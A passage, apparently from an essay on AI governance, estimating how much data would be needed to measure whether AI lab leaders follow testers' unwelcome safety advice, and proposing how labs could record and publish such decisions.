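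The formula for hospital infections gives a rough idea of how much data this comparison needs. If leaders follow unwelcome advice half the time when the team is small and three quarters of the time when it is large, researchers need about 55 pieces of unwelcome advice from each situation, or 110 in all. Five labs that each make a major release every 110 days produce about 17 releases a year. If a third of those lead to unwelcome advice, the study would take about 20 years.

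Including smaller decisions would make collecting enough data much faster. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about the model's first year, and labs also decide when to let their own staff use a model and whether to start a large training run. If each of the five labs recorded 40 decisions a year and a third of those led to unwelcome advice, there would be enough data in under two years. It would actually take somewhat longer because decisions at the same lab resemble each other.

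Labs could publish only totals, such as how often testers asked for a delay and how often they got one, and show the full records to the evaluators who already work inside some labs. Testers would have to record their advice before any executive commented on it. Otherwise, testers who know what their boss wants may ask for fewer delays, and the lab will seem to follow nearly all of their advice.
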